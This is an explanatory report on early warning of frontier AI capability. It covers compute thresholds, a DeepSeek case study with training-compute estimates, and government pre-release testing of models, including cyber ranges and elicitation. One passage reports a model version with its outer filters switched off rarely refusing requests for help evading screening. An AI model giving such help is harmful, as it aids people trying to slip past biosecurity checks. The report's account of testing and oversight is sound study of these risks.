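# Early warning of frontier AI capability: what testing, reporting laws and model tracking can show that counting chips cannot

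## What is early warning of AI capability, and why is counting chips not enough?

Early warning of AI capability means finding out what frontier models, which are among the most capable AI systems of their time, can do or will soon be able to do, early enough for someone to respond. The warning is mostly for officials who defend computer networks, control exports or decide whether a new law is needed. American and European regulators first judged models indirectly, by treating a large amount of computing power used to build a model as a sign that it was powerful. That approach came into question in January 2025, when models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built with comparatively little computing power set off a fall in technology shares. The chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in a day, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.

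Almost any event looks foreseeable afterwards, so "warning" needs a strict meaning. An early warning is a credible statement that a capability exists or is close, and it has to reach someone who can act before the effects of the capability arrive. Four things must happen:

1. A sign exists. The capability leaves some trace in the world, such as a test score, a technical paper, an order for chips or an odd incident.
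2. Someone observes the sign.
3. Someone judges it correctly, neither shrugging it off nor reading too much into it.
4. The judgement reaches a person who can act.

Each step can fail even when the others work. A law that makes companies publish more will produce more signs, but it won't help an agency that has no staff to read them. Researchers can also analyse the signs correctly but share their work only with each other, so that it never reaches an official.

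Lead time is the time between a warning and the event it warns of, so it depends on which event one picks. Suppose an agency learns on 1 March that a company will release a model on 1 June, and that the model can find flaws in widely used software. The agency has three months of lead time before the release. If it learns of this ability only on 8 June, by testing the released model, it had no lead time before the release but may still have some before criminals use the model. Release matters more for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because nobody can recall the copies.

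### Why governments count computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training compute is an amount of work and is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the main defence of the measure as a regulatory tool, shows how to convert speed into total operations. One Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 5,300 of those chips ten weeks, even at perfect efficiency.

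Counting chips appeals to regulators largely because it can be done early. A company has to reserve chips and money before a large training run, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will use before there is a model to test. Large runs are also hard to hide. The owner of a data centre can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data.

Training compute also correlates with capability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises, and models with lower error tend to do better on practical tasks. With a given design and training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay under a legal threshold gets a worse model. Heim and Koessler add that training cost rises with compute, so a high enough threshold exempts small firms. They estimate that chip rental alone costs about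 $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26.

A compute threshold is a legal rule that applies certain duties above a set amount of training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that compute was chosen because it combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one number that a developer can estimate fairly easily, although the Commission concedes that it is "an imperfect proxy". Developers should make the estimate before the main training run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold.

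California's threshold is ten times higher. The state's 2025 law on frontier developers, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same figure for its reporting rules until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

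### DeepSeek-V3 against the thresholds

Anyone with two numbers from a technical paper can estimate where a language model falls on this scale. For each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes in training, each parameter takes part in about two operations on the way forward, a multiplication and an addition. It takes part in about four more on the way back, when the training program works out how to adjust it. That gives the usual approximation:

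training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The Commission's guidelines offer this formula for dense models, in which every parameter works on every token. DeepSeek-V3, which the company released in December 2024, has a different design called mixture-of-experts. The network consists partly of many specialised blocks, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek (2024), in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, gives 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. The active parameters are the ones that do the arithmetic, so:

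6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the EU figure and a thirtieth of California's. (Putting the total of 671 billion into the formula would give 6 × 10^25, comfortably above the EU line and wrong by a factor of 18.)

The report also gives the chip-hours needed for a second estimate. DeepSeek spent 2.664 million chip-hours on the main training run, using 2,048 Nvidia H800s for just under two months. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. In a worked example for the H100, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation. Under the same assumptions, V3 used about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The lower figure of 3.3 × 10^24 would mean that the chips ran at about 35% of that peak, which is fairly typical. Both estimates are below half the EU threshold.

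Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models of 2024. It did worse than both on factual questions in English and slightly worse than Claude on engineering tasks, but led on several tests of mathematics and competitive programming. Neither the European nor the Californian duties applied yet in December 2024, so the comparison is only one of scale. The sign was in a public document where any official could have seen it, but someone who went by the compute figure alone would have placed V3 well behind the frontier, which is a failure at the third step, judgement.

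### What the count leaves out

Better algorithms are part of the explanation. The mixture-of-experts design let DeepSeek train a very large network while using only about an eighteenth of it for each token. Such gains accumulate across the field, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls them the most widely discussed structural threat to regulation by compute, because each year a given level of capability takes less computation and the models under a fixed compute threshold become more capable. Heim and Koessler agree, but expect the change to be gradual and want regulators to update the thresholds.

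The Commission can change its threshold, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, despite urging from experts and EU governments. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were about to exceed it. The threshold of 10^25 was by then too low to single out the most advanced models, yet it had been too high to include V3, so moving it in either direction would make one of these errors worse.

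Training compute is also a weaker guide to a model's capability when much of the improvement comes after pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. One later method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Heim and Koessler recommended not counting compute used after pre-training, since in 2024 it usually amounted to about 1% of pre-training compute. But they noted that these later improvements could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. By those figures, a model pre-trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold, could perform like one trained with between 2.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

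Developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning, and both the EU and California now count it. This closes part of the gap, but the scaling laws that justified the measure describe pre-training, so an operation used for reinforcement learning may not add the same capability as one used for pre-training. A model may also cross the threshold late, during refinements that its developer had not planned when it made the first estimate, which shortens the lead time.

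The count leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it replies, or produce many answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches an obligation to this kind of computation. It gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model must answer in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if the model can sample and reason at length. That hundredfold difference would take a model from California's threshold to well below Europe's. The paper presents these figures as hypothetical. There is little dispute, though, that computation at answer time can reduce the training a capability requires, and a trained model can gain abilities this way months after its developer reported the compute.

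Distillation, the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), breaks the link between computation and capability in a different way: the student gets some of the benefit of the computation spent on the teacher. DeepSeek, for example, transferred reasoning skill into V3 from its R1 series, models built to work through problems step by step. It did this in a post-training stage that took 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours, less than 0.2%. V3 then beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, on a well-known set of mathematics problems. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer must count the computation used to generate private training data of this sort, but not the computation used to train the teacher.

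Finally, a compute figure does not show when a model will be used. A company can notify Brussels before training begins, so officials may learn very early that a large model is coming. But they cannot learn from the notification when the company will finish the model, when its own engineers will start relying on it, or when the public will get it, so they cannot calculate how much lead time they have.

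### The case for keeping compute as a first filter

Because of weaknesses like these, the computer scientist Sara Hooker expects compute thresholds fixed in law to fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Hooker's view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Heim and Koessler answer that this criticism misunderstands the purpose of thresholds, which they would use to decide whom the regulator should look at. They grant that compute is a crude proxy for risk, because the correlations between compute and prediction error, prediction error and capability, and capability and risk are all imperfect. They would therefore leave other decisions, such as which safety measures a developer must take, to tests of the model.

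Other regulators work this way. EU law requires online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they pose, even though having many users is not itself a harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats thresholds for compute, capability and risk as separate instruments that cannot replace one another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the 10^26 line is practical because only a few companies can carry out training runs that large, once or twice a year, which keeps the burden small, and because an audit can start before the training does. Capability tests cannot start that early because they need a model to test.

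DeepSeek's case also counts less against the filter than it first appears to, because V3 roughly matched models that American companies had already released. A regulator watching for the first appearance of a dangerous ability anywhere in the world would have lost little by ignoring it. The surprise was who had caught up and how cheaply. But the spread of a capability matters too, especially when anyone can download the model. California's own documents show this tension. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned, lists DeepSeek's R1 among the frontier models of March 2025 and calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". About three months later, the legislature set the training-compute threshold for a frontier model at thirty times the amount used for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1.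 In the same law, it declared that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

The European Commission can designate a model as carrying systemic risk even if its training compute is below the EU's threshold, provided its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. To use that power, however, someone must already have observed the model and judged it correctly, which requires evidence about its capabilities.

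### Four direct approaches

Governments and researchers gather such evidence in four main ways. In pre-deployment testing, a government body such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) evaluates a model before the public can use it. Reporting laws require developers to report serious incidents to public authorities and to document the risks of their models. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the Californian and European laws for laboratory staff. Disclosure of internal deployment covers models that a company uses for its own work, released or not. To measure foreign models, testers obtain a model from abroad, usually after its release, and estimate its capability lag, meaning how many months earlier the leading models reached the same level.

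## What could be seen of DeepSeek's progress before January 2025?

DeepSeek did most of its work in public. It had released several models and more than ten papers before technology shares fell on 27 January 2025, so readers can check what an attentive outsider could have known on a given date.

### From a hedge fund to DeepSeek-V2

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI to make trading decisions. High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their export, and spun DeepSeek off in May 2023, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek Debates*. They write for SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm whose customers include financial firms.

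Chinese media ran glowing profiles of the startup that same year. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article, lists some of their details, including the company's aim of building AI as generally capable as a person and the size of its new office (1,950 square metres). CNAS's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) recounts that in December 2023 the authorities in Zhejiang province designated DeepSeek a "national high-tech enterprise", a status that brings tax breaks and research grants. An analyst could have gathered that DeepSeek was ambitious and well funded, but none of this was evidence of what its models could do. Many startups that failed probably had similar press coverage and official recognition.

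Much better evidence came on 6 May 2024, when DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2 as an open-weight model. (Some later accounts put the release in January or June, but SemiAnalysis wrote about it the next day.) The model had 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion were active for any one token. The SemiAnalysis article, *OpenAI Is Doomed?* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), estimated that V2 had taken a twentieth of the training compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, "while not being so far off in performance". It also found V2 better and cheaper to run than the mid-sized version of Meta's Llama 3, and concluded that "Chinese companies are now competitive".

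V2 also introduced the two ideas that later made V3 cheap. One was DeepSeek's version of the mixture-of-experts design, which used more than 160 small experts instead of the handful of large ones in earlier models. The other, multi-head latent attention, compresses the working memory in which a model stores the text it has already processed. Patel and colleagues estimated that it cuts this memory by about 93%, which lets the same chips serve far more users. In its V3 report in December, DeepSeek described both methods as thoroughly validated in V2. Methods that could help a Chinese laboratory get round a shortage of chips were therefore public more than seven months before V3 came out.

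People in the industry did notice DeepSeek's progress. Mok recounts that V2's prices set off a price war in China that drew in ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. In June a Bloomberg columnist wrote that DeepSeek's new programming model had impressed much of the global tech community. In July the founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued in a long interview with the Chinese technology site 36Kr that Chinese companies had enough money but lacked the confidence and organisation to innovate, and that Chinese AI would not follow others forever. The interview made Liang's intentions public, though founders often say such things.

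### The preview of November 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. About two months later, on 20 November, DeepSeek put a rival reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, on its website. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, gives the scores DeepSeek published. On the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for high-school students, R1-Lite-Preview scored 52.5% and o1-preview 44.6%. R1-Lite-Preview also led on a broader set of competition mathematics problems (91.6% to 85.5%) and narrowly on competitive programming (a rating of 1,450 to 1,428). It trailed on graduate-level science, a second programming test and logic puzzles.

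DeepSeek also showed that the model did better when it reasoned at greater length. Its AIME score rose from 21% with fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 66.7% with more than 100,000. So DeepSeek had evidently reproduced the main property of OpenAI's method as well as a few of its results. At the end of the announcement, which The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* quotes, DeepSeek promised open models "coming soon".

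Companies choose which scores to publish, so a sceptic had reason to wait for independent tests. Some appeared within the day. *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* was posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Its author had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind and wrote "now I don't know what to think". One commenter tested the model and found it level with o1-preview on high-school competition problems but worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story. These results gave a fair picture of the model and were public 61 days before R1 was released.

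DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December. Its report named an R1-series model as V3's teacher, so a careful reader could infer that DeepSeek already had a stronger reasoning model internally.

### What R1 was

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a paper on the method. In a later revision of that paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two models. They made the first, R1-Zero, by taking V3 as it stood after pre-training and applying reinforcement learning alone. For each question in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked each one automatically, either against the known result or by running the code on test cases, and gave a reward for a correct answer (plus another for setting out the reasoning in the required format). It then compared each answer with the others in its group:

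advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training program then adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the question provides no training signal. R1-Zero had no human-written solutions to copy, yet its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers grew much longer as it began to check and revise its work.

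R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese while it was reasoning. To make R1, the team first trained the model on thousands of readable examples, then alternated further reinforcement learning with training on ordinary writing and conversation. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME against 79.2% for OpenAI's full o1 (the version dated 17 December 2024), a gap too small to be meaningful. The two models were about level in competitive programming and in fixing software bugs, but R1 scored lower on graduate-level science (71.5% to 75.7%) and much lower on a test of factual recall (30.1% to 47.0%). DeepSeek took the o1 figures from OpenAI's own reports because the model was hard to access from China. Patel and colleagues complained at the time that DeepSeek had left out tests on which R1 did not lead. That complaint is too harsh on the revised paper, which includes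 several tests on which R1 scored lower than other models.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

Much of the excitement in January 2025 was about DeepSeek's estimate of V3's training cost, published in December. DeepSeek had multiplied the model's 2.788 million chip-hours by $2, an assumed hourly rent for an H800 chip, to get $5.576 million. Of this, $5.328 million was for pre-training, $238,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and $10,000 for post-training.

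The company stated in the same report that the sum excluded earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries, the purchase of the chips and the cost of serving users. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told a congressional committee that hundreds of experiments had come before the final run, and that comparing $5 million with the hundreds of millions American firms spend was therefore unfair. (Allen also told the committee that the figure omitted post-training, which is not quite right, given the $10,000.)

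Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis gave much larger figures. They estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer together had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and its export versions. They put server spending at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate the servers. Both sets of figures can be true, since the smaller one is the rent for a single successful run and the larger ones are the cost of owning and operating a fleet that two companies use for research, trading and customer service. The smaller figure is at least plausible, because the chip-hours match the size of the model and its training text, as the earlier calculation showed. The technology newsletter Stratechery reached the same conclusion on 27 January. The larger figures are outside estimates that DeepSeek has not confirmed.

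If the large estimate of DeepSeek's stock, 50,000 Hopper chips, is even roughly right, counting chips would have been more useful than it first seems. DeepSeek looked like a minor player judged by V3's training compute, but not by the number of chips it had. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei guessed that 50,000 was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. Amodei heads Anthropic, a direct competitor, and was arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China, but the comparison does not depend on that argument. A SemiAnalysis analyst had posted the 50,000 figure publicly in November 2024.

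Sources also disagree about DeepSeek's use of other companies' models. Patel and colleagues believed that some of its training data came from OpenAI's models, and Stratechery thought it would be odd if DeepSeek had not distilled its rivals' models. Guo and colleagues say they did not deliberately include such material in V3's pre-training, though the web pages they collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Either way, the $5.6 million excludes the cost of building the models that produced those answers.

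In January, DeepSeek published no training cost for R1. Patel and colleagues suspected that the company withheld the figure because it would reveal more chips than the company wanted to admit having. The revised paper gives 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rate of $2 per chip-hour, which is about a twentieth of V3's cost. These figures support Amodei's guess that R1 was probably very cheap to make once V3 existed. They again leave out preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a smaller model, and nobody outside the company has audited the figures.

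### Several surprises at once

On Monday 27 January, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* put the loss at $593 billion, a little above Mok's figure and the largest one-day loss for any company. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's app store. What people called "the DeepSeek shock" combined several pieces of news that had become public on different dates.

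| What surprised people | Earliest clear public sign | Days before 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company could train a competitive model with little compute | DeepSeek-V2, 6 May 2024 | 266 |
| Its reasoning models were close to OpenAI's | R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November 2024 | 68 |
| It would give a reasoning model away | The promise made with R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November 2024 | 68 |
| The final training of V3 cost about $5.6 million | V3 report, 26 December 2024 | 32 |
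| It would sell o1-level reasoning at a tiny fraction of OpenAI's price | R1's price list, 20 January 2025 | 7 |

R1's price was the newest information, and it may have mattered most to investors. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, according to S&P Global's comparison. Looking back in July, Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) thought in *DeepSeek Debrief* that fear of AI becoming a cheap commodity had overshadowed the technical achievement.

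Almost nobody foresaw the market's reaction, which the table leaves out. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, had covered R1 on 21 January and picked out its training method and low cost. On the day of the crash, he admitted that he had "totally failed to anticipate" how the news would affect the wider argument about the United States and China. Something similar had happened in September 2023, when the Chinese company Huawei stunned officials in Washington by launching a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip. The chip's manufacturer had shown a year earlier that it could make such chips, and specialists had written about it.

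### Who knew, and who said they did not

By the end of 2024, SemiAnalysis, the developers who used DeepSeek's programming models, and at least one rival laboratory had taken the company seriously. Amodei wrote that V3 should have made people take notice in December, adding "we certainly did".

Some accounts add the Pentagon to this list, but nothing in the news reports suggests that its staff assessed DeepSeek's software or told a superior that a Chinese laboratory was catching up. The Cipher Brief cites reports that Pentagon employees used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024, and treats this as a sign that parts of the security establishment knew of its abilities. Firstpost's *US Pentagon blocks DeepSeek AI after employees found connecting to Chinese servers* (2025) reports that military personnel began downloading earlier versions of DeepSeek's code to their workstations that autumn,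 at first without realising the connection to Chinese servers. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Staff Used DeepSeek's Chatbot for Days Before Block* (2025) dates the use of the new chatbot to late January, when employees connected to it for at least two days before the department's network agency cut off access on the 28th.

Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, and many leading AI developers, said they were surprised by DeepSeek's progress, according to The Cipher Brief. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call". In the newsletter From the New World, an author who worked on policy in Washington wrote, "At no point in 2024 did I hear DeepSeek mentioned in Washington." The author thinks common knowledge among researchers takes about two years to reach the capital. This is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with what the officials said.

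### Was it a surprise at all?

Angelo Calvello, an investment consultant writing in Institutional Investor, argues that R1 "should not have caught anybody off guard". He points to the earlier papers, DeepSeek's social media posts since October 2023, enthusiastic developers on Reddit, and a little-known blog that called the company a game-changer in mid-2024. V2 and R1-Lite-Preview support his case well because they came with numbers that others could check. The rest is weak evidence, since enthusiastic posts about new AI companies are very common and nobody could have acted on all of them. The right blog is also easier to find once one knows which company to search for.

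Even close observers lacked some of the facts. On 26 January 2025 an investor in China gathered dozens of researchers and practitioners to discuss DeepSeek, and the meeting's summary, translated by ChinaTalk, described a "relative dearth of high-quality information" about the company. Researchers also learned something from R1, to judge by their reaction. *DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025) collects responses from experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, one of whom had dined with machine-learning scientists on the day of the crash and found them excited, partly because the model's efficiency might let academics compete again. So a reader of the public record could have known by late November that DeepSeek was close to OpenAI's preview model in mathematics, but not that it would match the full o1 two months later.

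Amodei instead argued that the models were roughly on schedule, and guessed that better methods cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance about fourfold each year. The leading American models were about a year old, so a model of equal quality should have cost three to four times less to train. Amodei judged V3 to be worse than those models, enough to account for another factor of two in cost, so a cost about eight times lower would be "totally normal". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At $5.6 million, V3 was exactly on this trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only about five times cheaper and fell short of the trend.

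The numbers behind this argument are uncertain. The factor of two is Amodei's own judgement, Anthropic has not published Sonnet's exact cost, and Amodei wrote the essay after the crash. But Patel and colleagues cite the same fourfold estimate, and the conclusion would hold even if the numbers were off by a fair amount, because the popular comparison was between $6 million and billions. A cost trend does not show which company will achieve the expected savings first. For an official who tracks who can build what, the main news was that a Chinese company had done so. Amodei acknowledged that this had never happened before and called it "geopolitically significant".

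If DeepSeek's models were on trend, the market's reaction was the anomaly, and Amodei called Nvidia's fall "baffling". The timing partly supports this view. V3's training cost had been public for a month when the market fell. Google had released its own cheap reasoning model in December, and it drew little attention even though Patel and colleagues rated it as good as R1. Nvidia also regained about 9% the next day. But R1 had been out for only a week. Its weights, price and parity with the full o1 were all new, so investors had reason to revise their view of OpenAI's lead. It is harder to explain why they concluded that the world would need fewer Nvidia chips, because reasoning models use more computation for each answer.

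The Cipher Brief acknowledges that outsiders can hardly judge what the intelligence agencies knew, since much of the agencies' work is secret, but infers from officials' surprise that they received no proper warning. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because an official may receive a report and not read it, or may have reason to feign surprise.

The first of the four steps an early warning needs clearly worked, because DeepSeek published the signs itself. Specialists noticed them and mostly judged them correctly, SemiAnalysis as early as May 2024. Investors had access to that judgement, some of them as paying customers, so their mistakes came at the third step, mainly from taking the cost of one training run for the cost of a whole laboratory. The public evidence suggests that Washington failed at the fourth step, since a correct assessment existed for more than eight months without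 reaching the people who later said they were surprised. The agencies may also have failed earlier, by not looking or by misjudging what they saw, but only their own files could show whether they did.

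## What do governments learn by testing models before release?

The warning about DeepSeek appeared in a specialist newsletter but did not reach officials. Pre-deployment testing gives officials a more direct source, because the government's own staff produce the results. But the staff see only the models that companies hand over, sometimes just days before everyone else.

### How a test works

Companies take part by agreement, on terms that cover matters such as confidentiality, computer security and the company's intellectual property. The developer then supplies one or more versions of the model. A finished product refuses many dangerous requests, so testing that version alone would mostly measure the refusals. Developers therefore often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement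 by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI.

Some of the tasks that testers give the model are small, such as finding a single flaw in a program. The largest are cyber ranges, imitation company networks that the model must break into and move through without help. One range at UK AISI, The Last Ones, has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

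A model may score poorly because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. To rule out the second explanation, testers give the model suitable tools, plenty of time and several attempts, which specialists call elicitation. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its ranges. Performance was still rising at that limit, so the score is better read as a minimum. The institute also thinks its tests may slightly underestimate open-weight models because nobody had tuned the set-up for them, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

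Testers also run older models on the same tasks. A 40% success rate means little by itself, but it is alarming if the best model three months earlier scored 2%.

The developer usually hears the results first. SecureBio, a private organisation that tests models for biological risks, has published the dates of one such exchange in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026, 22 days before release, and delivered preliminary findings four days later. One early version, with the outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused all of them, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November. (Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix strengthened a second line of defence.)

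After testing a model, the testers either publish the results or keep them secret. A secret result can still be an early warning if it reaches an official who can act on it. But it does not help a hospital or an allied government that never hears of it, and outsiders cannot check whether the testers judged the model correctly.

### The American agreements

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that had not yet been released.

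The agreements cover tests both before and after release, and NIST gives only a total, without any results, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 40 could have given a warning before release. The arrangement seems well designed for getting results to other agencies. Evaluators from across the government may take part, a task force of national-security specialists gives regular feedback, and the agreements allow tests in classified facilities.

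### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at hacking. The third section of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to build two things.

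The first was a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, sets the threshold after consulting other officials. The order defines a frontier model by its cyber capabilities, whereas California's law uses training compute.

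The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The company can also help choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The section explicitly creates no licensing requirement.

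The 30 days count back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release. If those partners receive a model two weeks before everyone else, the government could have had it for up to 44 days by the public launch. An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window. The 30 days are a maximum and there is no minimum, so a company that gave the NSA a single day would still comply with the text.

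The order also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to act on what the tests find. The clearinghouse is to look for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and coordinate the distribution of patches. The order does not name CAISI, though the Commerce Department has a consulting role through NIST. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* proposes strengthening CAISI as the main federal institution for frontier AI safety.

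The administration finished the framework on time and kept it secret. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The legal group Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the text under freedom-of-information law, as it describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Within days the government gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

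On 29 September the White House announced a further executive order and an accord with the industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters for Britain, though any such ban cannot have been total, because UK AISI got a pre-release version of an OpenAI model in November.

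### Is taking part really voluntary?

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use. On 26 June OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Conner concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only", because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, makes the same argument about the order.

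In June the government used export controls, and OpenAI complied with a mere request. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, had argued that the courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit scheme with no basis in statute. That may be right about permits, but export controls are a separate power.

This pressure probably both helps and hurts early warning. More companies will submit their models if refusal is risky. But a company that could lose its launch date over a bad result has a reason to help the testers as little as it can, and elicitation depends on the developer's help. OpenAI was already uneasy in June, when it complied but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

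### Who checks the NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides whether a model meets it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. It accepts that another layer of review takes time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff.

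The objection slightly overstates what is in the order. The Treasury and the federal cyber-defence agency, CISA, share the job of developing the benchmark, and the order names the NSA's director in the sentence about the threshold. For individual models, it refers only to "the Federal Government", so the unpublished framework may give that decision to someone else. The proposed remedy also has a weakness. The research centres would be independent of the AI companies, but they work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

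The main worry is still justified. If the NSA set the threshold too high, no model would qualify, and outsiders could not tell whether that was because no model was dangerous. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could train their models on published questions and attackers could learn from them. But this does not justify keeping secret the rules on who decides or the number of models that have been through the process.

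### Zero Energy: what one test picked up

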